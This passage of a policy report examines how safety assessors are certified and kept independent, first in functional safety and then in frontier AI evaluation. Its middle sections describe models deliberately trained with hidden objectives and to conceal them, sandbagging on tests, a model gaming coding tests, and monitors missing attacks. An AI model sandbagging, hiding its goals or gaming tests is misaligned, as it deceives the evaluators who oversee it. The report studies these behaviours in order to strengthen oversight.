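Certificates also cover limited fields. TÜV Rheinland has separate courses for process plants, machinery, cars, and the design of hardware and software. Even a certificate for the right industry may not be enough. HSE gives the example of someone who is competent to write engine management software but may not know how a computer-controlled suspension can fail.

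Most of these certificates expire. TÜV Rheinland's FS Engineer certificate is valid for five years, and its FS Expert certificate, which costs €5,000, is valid for three. TÜV NORD, a separate company, renews its lower two certificates every three years after a one-day workshop and a written test, and audits holders of the highest one again. A workshop and a test can show that people have kept up with the standards, but not whether the assessments they did in the meantime were good.

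### Approving an organization

CASS (Conformity Assessment of Safety-related Systems) is a British scheme for assessment against IEC 61508. It focuses on how certification bodies carry out assessments, and accreditation of those bodies covers their procedures as well as their people. The scheme's templates divide the standard into separate items so that different assessors check the same things.

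The 61508 Association (2023) traces the software template to a 2009 edition. Its editors revised it for the 2010 version of the standard, with comments from certification bodies and from UKAS, the British accreditation body. The Association also offers a CASS template for download, so a company can see beforehand what an assessor is likely to look for. This makes assessments more consistent, but it also makes it easier to prepare documents to fit the template.

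A reviewer approving an organization can check things that no personal certificate covers, such as whether the organization matches people to jobs, supervises newcomers and reviews reports before they go to the client. Generowicz notes that companies need a competence management system before they can get their functional safety management certified. At I&E Systems, the Australian consultancy in Generowicz's case study, project managers match each activity to the competence it requires, and people working under supervision cannot sign documents as approved.

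The disadvantage of approving organizations is that a firm may win approval on the strength of its senior staff and then send a customer someone much less experienced. The ISA Working Group's advice to justify the actual team's competence in writing reduces this risk, and the group applies the same requirements to subcontractors. A customer therefore has reason to check both the organization and the individuals it sends.

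### What exams and experience can show

Generowicz argues that no certificate is a good measure of competence. Exams can test whether someone understands the standards, can calculate how often hardware will fail, and knows how to design a system with backup components, but they cannot practicably test whether someone can inspect software, tell whether failure data are relevant, work out how a change affects safety, or judge another person's competence. Generowicz makes this criticism while holding an FS Expert certificate, but is also arguing for the IET criteria, which their employer, I&E Systems, already uses.

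The abilities that exams miss seem to matter more for preventing accidents than the ones they test. Generowicz cites an analysis of 35 major incidents between 1987 and 2012, which attributed at least 90% of them to several systematic failures, such as mistakes in specification, design or operation, rather than to random equipment failure alone. An engineer can be very good at calculating the likelihood of random failures and still overlook a mistake in the specification.

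Evidence from real work is a better test of these abilities. At I&E Systems, people first assess themselves against the criteria, then have a qualified assessor examine documents they have produced. The evidence must be recent, relevant to the technology and verifiably the person's own work. HSE also recommends having supervisors observe people and paying attention to repeated mistakes. An experienced colleague could, for example, sit in on an assessor's interviews and review the same project files.

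Long experience is weaker evidence of competence for assessors than for many other professionals, because assessors rarely learn what they missed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessor approves 100 shutdown systems with the same hidden flaw, which raises the chance of failure on each demand from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If each plant needs its system once every ten years, there will be about 100 demands in a decade and, on average, one failure. The chance of no failure is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Routine tests would reveal some flaws sooner, but an assessor could easily make the same mistake for ten years and take the clean record as proof of skill.

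Generowicz compares how many people hold each certificate, but has no data on whether certificate holders find more faults than other assessors. exida calls the CFSE the best demonstration of competency in the world, also without such data. Pass rates and the number of certificate holders do not show whether a program makes assessors better at finding faults, since a program could be demanding and popular without doing so.

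A direct test would be to give certified and uncertified assessors the same project file, with faults planted in it, and count the faults each group finds and the false alarms it raises. The groups would need similar experience, because most CFSE holders have worked for at least seven years and might do better even if studying for the exam had taught them nothing. Before hiring an assessor, a company could try a small version of the test using an old project whose faults it has already found.

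## What AI safety assessors need to know and how it can be tested

Testing assessors with deliberate faults is easier in AI than in a chemical plant, because researchers can train a flaw into a language model and give assessors the model to examine. Several groups have done this since 2025. But most credentials for AI assessors still depend on courses, exams and reviews of procedures, and the field has no agreed list of what an assessor should know. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, describes the necessary combination of skills as unclear.

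### The skills involved

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have, at a minimum, deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with specialists for dangers such as biological weapons. In practice, this expertise consists of five skills: elicitation, statistics, knowledge of the relevant danger, security, and auditing.

Elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because the tester set the test up badly, or because it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. In July 2025, several governments' AI institutes gave two AI agents a set of hacking puzzles. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of a fault in the test environment, such as a missing file, in 40% of one agent's failed attempts and 13%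 of the other's. The puzzles were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores. The first agent also gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts. An evaluator who looked only at the final score could mistake a missing file or a lack of persistence for a lack of ability.

Assessors need to understand statistics because AI agents are inconsistent. In one test, each agent had ten attempts at each of 79 puzzles, and on about half of the puzzles it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Suppose an agent solves a certain puzzle one time in five. An assessor who gives it a single attempt will miss this ability 80% of the time, while one who gives it ten attempts will miss it only about 11% of the time (0.8^10). Even after ten failures in a row, a success rate of up to 26% can't be ruled out at the usual 95% confidence level. Assessors also need to know how to design an experiment,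 for example by writing down what will count as success before seeing any results.

Assessors need to understand the danger they are testing for in order to interpret the results. In the same exercise, a Canadian team tested whether agents would leak sensitive information when working in Farsi. One model appeared 8 percentage points safer in Farsi than in English. But the team, which included native speakers, noticed that the agents often started a harmful task in Farsi and then failed to operate the tools they needed to finish it. The team concluded that the model was less capable in Farsi rather than more cautious, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. Biologists do similar work when they assess a model's answers about pathogens, because an answer can sound expert and still be useless in a laboratory.

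Security covers how well a company protects its models and data. Brundage and colleagues note that many firms already offer penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a client's systems. These specialists can test whether an outsider could steal a model but may not think to check whether someone could have tampered with its training data.

Auditors need to be able to trace a company's claims back to its records and check that the model the evaluators tested is the one customers use. If a company says a model scored below its danger threshold, an auditor should ask whether the company set the threshold before or after seeing the score.

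### Why a team needs these skills, and what its lead must know

These skills come from separate careers, and few people have worked in more than one or two of those careers. British assurance firms told DSIT that they struggle to find employees with the full range of skills. One practitioner quoted in *Where will AI assurance skills come from?*, an article from the accountants' institute ICAEW, said there was no university course for the work and that people teach themselves. Requiring every assessor to have all five skills would therefore exclude nearly everyone, so it makes more sense to require that the team have them collectively.

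A team with all the necessary skills can still miss a risk that becomes clear only when its members combine their findings. Suppose a biologist finds that a model would help people make a pathogen if someone removed its safeguards, and a security tester finds that an outsider could steal the model. The biologist may not worry much, because the public version refuses such requests, and the security tester may think of theft as a commercial problem. Together, the findings mean that a thief could remove the safeguards and use the model to help make a pathogen.

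Brundage and colleagues describe a lead auditor who coordinates the specialists and takes responsibility for the scope, conclusions and report of the whole audit. They warn that responsibility can be diluted when several organizations share the work.

The lead therefore needs to be strong in auditing and know enough about elicitation and statistics to tell whether a specialist's result supports the conclusion drawn from it. For example, the lead should be able to ask a virologist what evidence would change the virologist's conclusion, but doesn't need to be a virologist. A law that requires "demonstrated competence", as Illinois's does, would be easier to apply if each team had to state in writing who covers which skill.

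### What existing credentials test

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for organizations that certify AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to govern its AI. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management systems themselves. ISO/IEC 42006 builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and adds requirements specific to AI, including some for auditors' competence. In Britain, UKAS has been developing accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers under ISO/IEC 17021-1.

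An accreditor can use these standards to check whether a certifier has suitable staff and sound procedures for auditing governance. But the certifier's clients want to know whether they manage AI properly, and answering that doesn't require finding out what a skilled attacker could do with a model. A certifier could therefore meet these standards and still be a poor choice for testing a frontier model.

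Individuals can obtain certificates too. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit information technology, offers one called Advanced in AI Audit to people who already have an auditing qualification. Its exam covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. DSIT also mentions the AI governance certificate of the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. Such exams can show that someone knows which records to request or what a fairness measure means. As in functional safety, they are much weaker evidence of whether the person would find a flaw that nobody had pointed out.

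DSIT reviewed the existing certificates in 2025 and found their quality difficult to judge. None came from an issuer that UKAS had accredited. DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute also found that assurance firms mostly train AI auditors themselves, because relevant courses are expensive and of little practical use to auditors.

The 2026 offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the standards company AIUC pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1's quarterly tests of AI agents. This division of work is sensible, and repeating the tests accounts for changes in the agents. However, the tests measure the agents' weaknesses and not the testers' ability to find them. Desai calls the offering promising but argues that better methods cannot guarantee credible results unless assessors also demonstrate their expertise. Experience testing agents would also not show that someone can judge whether a frontier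 model could help make a biological weapon.

In the foreword to *AI assessments*, by EY and ACCA, an association of accountants, the head of the International Federation of Accountants writes that accountants are already equipped to evaluate systems, interpret data and exercise sound judgment. The profession would benefit if regulators agreed. The claim is plausible for auditing governance and evidence, but accountants' training does not cover elicitation or biology. *AI assessments* also found that existing rules for AI assessments differ widely in the competence they require.

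The accreditation program that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover more of the five skills. Applicants would first show a basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn endorsements in specialties such as capability evaluation, alignment, information security or biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would let newcomers learn on real audits. The proposal also includes extra training for academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills.

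### Britain's plan for a profession

DSIT considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes that firms use, and accrediting firms. It decided to start with individuals. Certifying processes can be slow and expensive, and DSIT feared that it would imply a consensus on good practice that does not yet exist. Accrediting firms requires standards to accredit them against, and few exist yet. Even for individuals, DSIT thought it might be too early for a regulated profession with its own official standard.

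In June 2026, the government announced a consortium to do the groundwork. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it, and the other members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in its first year:

- a framework of skills and competencies
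- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering practitioners
- requirements for the information that assessors need from their clients
- recommendations on data standards, international compatibility and the future of the profession

This work is meant to lead to a certification scheme, starting with AI auditing, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

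A skills framework would give employers and course providers a common target, but it would not test whether someone has the skills, and a register might show only that someone has accepted a code of ethics. The consortium also has to serve a broad market. DSIT counted 524 companies in British AI assurance, whose work includes checking systems for bias and reviewing clients' AI governance. A framework that suits most of them could easily include eliciting dangerous abilities only as a minor specialty. It would help if the consortium tried out its framework on people who had also taken a practical test, to see which listed skills correlate with finding more flaws.

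### Audits of models with planted flaws

In the best-known practical test, held in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it predicted would score well with the automated graders used in AI training, even when users would not want it. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

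The three successful teams had access to the model's internal weights and its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but because only one team lacked this access, nobody can tell whether a more skilled team would have succeeded without it. In another 2025 exercise, which Sheshadri and colleagues also describe, question-and-answer access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging.

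Exercises with human teams are hard to repeat because they take up the time of scarce experts, and a team that knows the answer cannot take the same test again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a larger test for AI agents. They chose 14 hidden behaviors, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They used two methods to train each behavior into a model, then two methods to train the model not to confess. Using every combination produced 56 models.

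The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questioned a model for a limited time and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Its success depended greatly on the tools, as a selection of the results shows.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
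|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper that writes many different openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A helper that gets the model to write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper that gives the model many pieces of plain text to continue | 58.0% |

The "honesty" tool did harm because models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time on these false leads. Other investigations failed even though the agents had good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. A tool that examines a model's internal activity pointed to competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for cheating. In the arithmetic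 from the start of this report, these agents saw the evidence but did not find the flaw.

The agent also did worse on harder tests. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of its investigations of the easiest group of models and 22.2% of its investigations of the hardest. A success rate is not very informative unless we know how hard the flaws were to find. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident in ordinary training.

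The scoring would have to be stricter for human assessors. An agent that makes nine wrong guesses and one right one gets full marks, but a company that received those ten guesses in a report would have to investigate them all.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have tested models together in three published exercises. Their network has ten members and, according to AISI (2026), is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines what each member did in these exercises.

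| Exercise | Subject | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A pilot test of one model | The American, British and Singaporean institutes led; other members' roles are undocumented |
| February 2025 | Safety in ten languages, and cybersecurity | Singapore ran all the language tests; Australia also ran tests of its own |
| July 2025 | AI agents: fraud, leaks of sensitive information, and hacking | Singapore led on fraud and leaks, with variations by France and South Korea; Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests |

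The pilot was partly a comparison of methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as the group then called itself, tested the model on two software platforms, and members discussed how differences in their methods had affected the results.

The hacking tests of July 2025 came closest to a comparison between teams. Three institutes ran the same two models on the same two sets of puzzles, starting with common settings to ensure their systems were consistent. Each institute then changed different settings, such as how much text an agent could produce or how random its output was. They analyzed the results together to improve their methods, not to rank the institutes.

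The exercises provide even less information about the members that ran no models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks, and both Kenya and Canada translated material and analyzed results, but Adan and colleagues found no record of either country running a model in any of the three exercises. The records don't show whether they lacked the ability or the equipment, or had agreed to do other work.

Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after the third. But the network has continued to work on common methods, and in July 2026 NAAIMES (2026) published a best-practice guide whose topics include how to run and debug an evaluation.

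### From joint exercises to proficiency tests

Medical and chemical laboratories already have a routine way to compare skill, called proficiency testing. An organizer sends the same sample to many laboratories, which analyze it separately and report what they found. The organizer then calculates a score for each one:

z = (reported result − reference value) / allowed spread

By a common convention, a score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning and one beyond 3 is a failure. Suppose the organizer has established that a model can solve 40% of a set of hacking puzzles, and allows a spread of 5 percentage points. A team that reports 28% gets a score of (28 − 40) / 5 = −2.4. This is a warning, so the team should look for mistakes such as missing files or poor instructions to the model.

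When this test is used for AI, a high score should prompt a check of the team's method before anyone counts it as an error. A chemist can prepare a sample with a known amount of lead, but nobody knows the limit of a model's abilities, only the best result obtained so far. In this example, a team that reports 52% also gets a score of 2.4, but it may simply be better at elicitation than the organizer.

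Assessors can be tested on models with planted flaws, because the organizer knows the answer. A fair test would vary the type and difficulty of the flaws and include some models without planted flaws, to measure false alarms. It would use new flaws in every round, since participants will share what they found. Teams would also need the same access to the models, or the results would measure access as well as skill.

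The number of models also affects how precisely a test measures a team's skill. If a team finds the flaw in three out of four models, its true success rate could plausibly be from 19% to 99%. If it finds 30 out of 40, the range narrows to 59% to 87%. Few human teams could spend days on each of 40 models, so a single round could identify very weak teams but could not rank the good ones. To rank those, organizers would have to combine results over several years or use shorter tasks.

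None of this would test whether someone can audit a company. For that, organizers could write fictional company records with planted contradictions, such as a release approval that predates the safety test it cites. For real audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat the work with equivalent access, and measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Agreement between auditors is useful evidence, but weaker than matching a known answer, because two auditors with the same training may overlook the same thing.

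The institutes' network would be a natural organizer of proficiency tests because it already has the platforms and its members are used to working together. It would have to change how it divides the work, because a proficiency test can only assess participants who run the models themselves. Adan and colleagues recommend, for other reasons, that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part.

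### When AI agents do much of the testing

AI agents make some of this easier. Unlike a human team, an agent can start each test with no memory of the last one, so an assessor can run it on hundreds of models with planted flaws. But the result applies only to the tested combination of model and tools. The agent built by Sheshadri and colleagues improved its score from 35.5% to 58.0% with a different tool and the same underlying model. An assessor who updates either the model or the tools needs to test the combination again.

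People then need to be good at checking the agents' work. In the July 2025 exercise, two AI models and human annotators judged whether agents had behaved safely in the same cases. In Farsi, the AI judges disagreed with the humans in 22% and 27% of cases. In French, they disagreed in 10% and 14% of fraud cases, and in 20% and 34% of cases about leaks. One judge's errors in Farsi were mostly too lenient for fraud but more often too strict for leaks, so a single correction would not have fixed both. Newer models are probably better judges, but an assessor can only confirm this by having people judge a sample of the same cases. Those people need to know the language and the danger well enough to recognize the AI's mistakes.

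Widespread use of the same agent would also make second opinions less valuable. In the invented example at the start of this report, a second assessor raised the chance that a flaw would be reported from 0.36 to about 0.56, but only because the two assessors made their mistakes independently. If both rely on the same agent with the same tools and miss the same flaws, the chance stays close to 0.36. Anyone who hires two firms should ask which agents each uses, how often those agents found planted flaws of the relevant kind, and how many false alarms they raised.

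## Financial and personal ties between AI assessors and developers

An assessor could find every planted flaw in a practice model and still be lenient with a real developer, perhaps because the developer pays the assessor's fee or might later offer the assessor a job. The functional safety standards mostly regulate an assessor's position in an organization, and of those described above, only IEEE 1012 covers money in much detail. The people now proposing rules for AI assessors focus more on money and relationships, partly because the field is so small that many of its experts own shares in a developer or know people who work for one.

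Many of the proposals come from Brundage and colleagues and from AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations that Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote in 2025 and the AI Evaluator Forum recommends. Some of the people who wrote these rules would have to follow them. Stosz works at Transluce, and Brundage's other coauthors include staff of METR and of Apollo Research, which also evaluates frontier models. This is a reason to check whether the rules are too lenient, although several of them would cost these organizations money or make it harder for them to recruit.

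### Fees

Brundage and colleagues, citing AEF-1, rule out fees that depend on a favorable result, because they give the assessor a reason to deliver one. Even with a fixed fee, an assessor may fear that a harsh report will lose them next year's contract. That fear grows with the client's share of the assessor's income. A firm that gets 5% of its revenue from a developer can afford to lose the contract, while one that gets 60% would probably have to lay people off.

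Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to avoid getting a "material" share of their revenue from any one client, meaning a share that could reasonably seem to threaten their independence. Other professions typically set this limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues are unsure what the limit should be for AI. There are so few frontier developers that auditors may struggle to stay below 15%, and a higher limit might be necessary.

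Arithmetic supports this doubt. A firm that audits only frontier developers and charges them all the same fee needs at least 7 clients to keep each below 15% of its revenue, and at least 11 to keep each below 10%. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so a firm that audited all six would get about 17% of its revenue from each. If each paid $3 million a year, the firm would need $2 million a year from other work to bring each developer's share down to 15%, or $12 million to bring it down to 10%.

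Large accounting and consulting firms could easily meet either limit, but a specialist that charged for its work probably couldn't. A strict limit would therefore favor financially secure firms over firms that know a lot about models. It would also push specialists to seek other paid work, which might include advising developers. A limit of about 25%, with public disclosure of each client's share, seems better until there are more companies to audit.

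### Shares

Evaluators who own shares in a developer can lose money by reporting a flaw in its product. For example, if an evaluator owns $2 million of the developer's stock and finds a flaw that would lower the share price by 5% if it became public, publicly reporting it would cost the evaluator $100,000. Few people would hide a dangerous flaw to avoid that loss, but some might decide that a borderline result needs another month of testing.

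Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and that they disclose any indirect interest, such as units in an index fund that owns the company's shares. Other team members may hold equity but should disclose it. The rule is more lenient for them because many frontier AI experts hold equity, and excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. Many developers are also still private, so their former employees can't always sell shares at short notice. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), states more simply that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they are evaluating.

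The more lenient rule is weak because a lead auditor depends on specialists. If a virologist with shares in the developer concludes that a model gives no useful help with pathogens, a lead who isn't a virologist may not notice if that judgment is slightly too generous. Readers who see the disclosure know to be careful, but not how much to discount the conclusion. It would be safer to have a second specialist without shares check any judgment on which the overall conclusion depends. The ban also covers only shares in the company under audit, so a lead auditor could own shares in a rival and have a reason to exaggerate.

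### Advice on the controls under review

An assessor who helped design a safeguard has a reason not to discover that it fails. Consulting can also be worth much more than the audit, in which case a developer could punish a harsh report by canceling only the consulting contract. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between assurance and other services, as the ISA Working Group does for functional safety.

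If assessors may not advise the developers they assess, a developer loses the advice of whoever best understands a flaw the assessment found. If only a handful of people are experts in a subject, such as monitoring AI agents for misbehavior, a developer that hires one as an adviser has one fewer available as an assessor.

The line between testing and advice isn't always clear. According to its website, METR has red-teamed the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents. Reporting that a monitor missed an attack is ordinary assessment. But if METR also recommended a particular repair and later had to judge whether the repaired monitor kept the risk low, it would be partly judging its own idea. Under one workable rule, the assessor would describe the failure in enough detail to reproduce it and leave the choice of repair to the developer.

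### Past and future jobs

Assessors who used to work for an AI company may feel loyal to it or resent it, and they may share the assumptions that led its staff to overlook a flaw. The prospect of a future job may be a bigger problem. AI companies usually pay far more than nonprofits, and an assessor who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to annoy its managers. The cooling-off periods described at the start of this report would address both problems.

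If a long cooling-off period would be too restrictive, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting people who recently left a developer work on its audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, but not lead it. They acknowledge that a subcontractor could then do all the real work while someone else leads in name only, so they suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which they say has improved results in financial auditing. They also want auditors to justify any departure from the usual rules and disclose it prominently.

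A cooling-off period for people who leave audit work would mostly hurt the evaluators' own recruitment. A young researcher choosing between a nonprofit and an AI company may avoid the nonprofit if working there would bar them from the company for two years. A narrower rule might achieve most of the benefit. Evaluators would have to report any job talks with a developer immediately and stop working on that developer's assessment, and only lead auditors would have to wait before joining a company they had audited.

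### Friends and shared offices

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). METR also works from Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself, since accountants generally have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they are auditing.

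Personal ties could affect a finding without anyone intending it. An evaluator may accept a friend's weak explanation, or soften a sentence that would embarrass someone they see socially. But the accounting rule works partly because a large firm can easily replace one accountant with another. METR might be unable to assess any company if it had to withdraw whenever one of its staff had a friend there.

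Recusing individuals would be less burdensome. Staff could declare close relationships privately to their own organization, which would keep them off the relevant assessment and publish the number of people it had excluded. Brundage and colleagues propose public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. These would suit shareholdings and board seats much better than friendships or romantic relationships, since few people want their romantic history made public.

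### Free computing credits

Testing an AI model can be expensive. One round of a test with 200 tasks, each run ten times at $20 a run, would cost $40,000. Developers often give evaluators free tokens, the units in which they bill for use of their models.

Tokens for testing the developer's own model are necessary for the test, like the sample a manufacturer supplies to a testing laboratory. General credits are more like income. METR uses the tokens it gets from AI companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would affect work unrelated to the company that supplied them.

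Adan and colleagues' framework for analyzing who controls evaluation infrastructure distinguishes philanthropic grants from credits. An evaluator controls a grant for as long as it lasts, but has only partial control over credits because the provider can withdraw them. This suggests an inexpensive rule: developers should commit credits in advance for a fixed period and give up the right to cancel them over a finding. Developers would still have influence when the credits came up for renewal. To remove that influence too, evaluators would have to buy tokens at the normal price, with donors or governments covering the cost.

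### Access, and what AEF-1 requires

Access is harder to replace than money because only the developer can grant it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor whose payment doesn't depend on the results may still believe that future access depends on them. Adan and colleagues describe the researcher Meredith Whittaker's similar argument that people who depend on the industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might endanger future access, even if nobody censors them.

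AEF-1 addresses part of this problem. As Adan and colleagues describe it, the standard requires:

- access that at least lets evaluators send the model whatever queries they like, and ideally lets them examine its internals
- enough computing power for repeated and exploratory testing
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- "analytic autonomy", meaning that the evaluators control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results

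According to Brundage and colleagues, this autonomy means that evaluators should define their own measures, decide how to elicit the behavior they are looking for, and choose what counts as success or failure, instead of confirming that the company's preferred test gives the result the company reported. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

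These conditions would prevent a developer from rigging the result through a narrow scope or an impossible deadline. But AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, so an evaluation can meet every condition and the evaluators may still worry about whether the company will invite them back. A longer agreement would help more. The developer could promise access to its next several models and agree not to end the arrangement because of a finding. That could leave it stuck with a careless evaluator, so the agreement would need exceptions for leaks and poor work, and preferably an outside arbitrator to decide whether they apply.

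### Where two of Anthropic's evaluators get their money

METR is a nonprofit that asks the public for donations. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment described below. Taking no payment removes the tie that revenue limits are meant to control, but the credits, the social ties and the need for access remain. Donations could also bring the conflict back indirectly, for example if a large donor owned shares in a developer.

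Accenture, another of the evaluators that Anthropic names, is a consulting firm with annual revenue of about $70 billion. A fee of $3 million would be about 0.004% of that, so Accenture would meet any limit on revenue from one client. But in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to help large companies adopt Claude, and a report that frightened customers away from Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales. Under a rule based only on audit fees, Accenture would rank as more independent than a small firm with no other interest in Anthropic's success.

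### The terms on which METR publishes

METR has been unusually open about how its relationships with companies affect its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment that relied on companies' cooperation. METR offered participants a "silent exit", which presumably let a company drop out without METR announcing it. It also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims. METR showed participants a draft a week before publication, to notify them rather than to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response.

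METR attributes the exit option and its restraint over redactions to the need for good working relationships, and no company had to threaten it. Some details that supported the report's main claims were also removed without a note to readers. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the disclosure is also good evidence that dependence on access can change what an honest evaluator publishes.

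METR has still published findings that a company would not welcome. In May 2026, it concluded that the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized the use of a staff survey as evidence, citing the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, among other problems. This counts against Gyges's view that METR is not meaningfully independent, but it doesn't settle the matter, because outsiders can't see any criticisms METR withheld. Criticizing an argument also harms a developer less than calling for a delayed release.

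### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its most thorough assessment so far, METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's AI development. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyze the data.

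This adds up to about 28 weeks of one person's work, while functional safety assessors typically spend only a day or two on site. Gyges had argued in September that METR didn't have enough staff to check Anthropic. A team of this size couldn't examine the whole company, but it could look closely at one question.

METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025:

| What METR estimated | Best estimate | Uncertainty |
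|---|---|---|
| How fast Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks | About 2 times the earlier rate | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
| Growth in Anthropic's index of benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same growth, when METR includes models from all developers | 1.4 times the earlier rate | Two possible explanations |
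| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | "Substantially uncertain" |

The 1.9 figure depends partly on how METR analyzed the data, and other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later growth look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Choosing between these explanations takes judgment, so the conclusion may depend on who the assessor is.

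Access also let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

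The public wording was literally consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so checking the sentence for accuracy might have found no error. A reader could still have concluded that the true figure was 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed the threshold meant as an early warning.

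### A conclusion without most of its evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's account, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

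This reason is plausible because competitors would want data on how a company speeds up its research, and publishing them might speed up the whole industry. Anthropic would also probably have shown METR much less without a right to redact. But a company could give the same reason for removing evidence that was merely embarrassing, and readers can't tell the difference. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out.

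METR controlled its own judgment and could publish it, but Anthropic controlled most of the evidence. METR's ties therefore matter more, because readers have to rely more on its word. In an invented example, two readers each initially see a 50% chance that Anthropic's progress has doubled. The first trusts METR to announce a doubling 90% of the time if it has happened and 10% of the time if it hasn't, so METR's announcement raises this reader's confidence to 90%. The second suspects that METR's ties distort its judgment and puts these chances at 60% and 40%, so the same announcement raises this reader's confidence only to 60%. Publishing the evidence would help the second reader most, because that reader could then examine it without having to trust METR.

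Missing evidence is also a bigger problem in AI than in accounting, where an accountant can keep a client's records confidential and still apply rules that everyone knows. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of losing control of AI has no comparable settled methods, and that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. In the November assessment, for example, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite uncertain about what to make of it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it.

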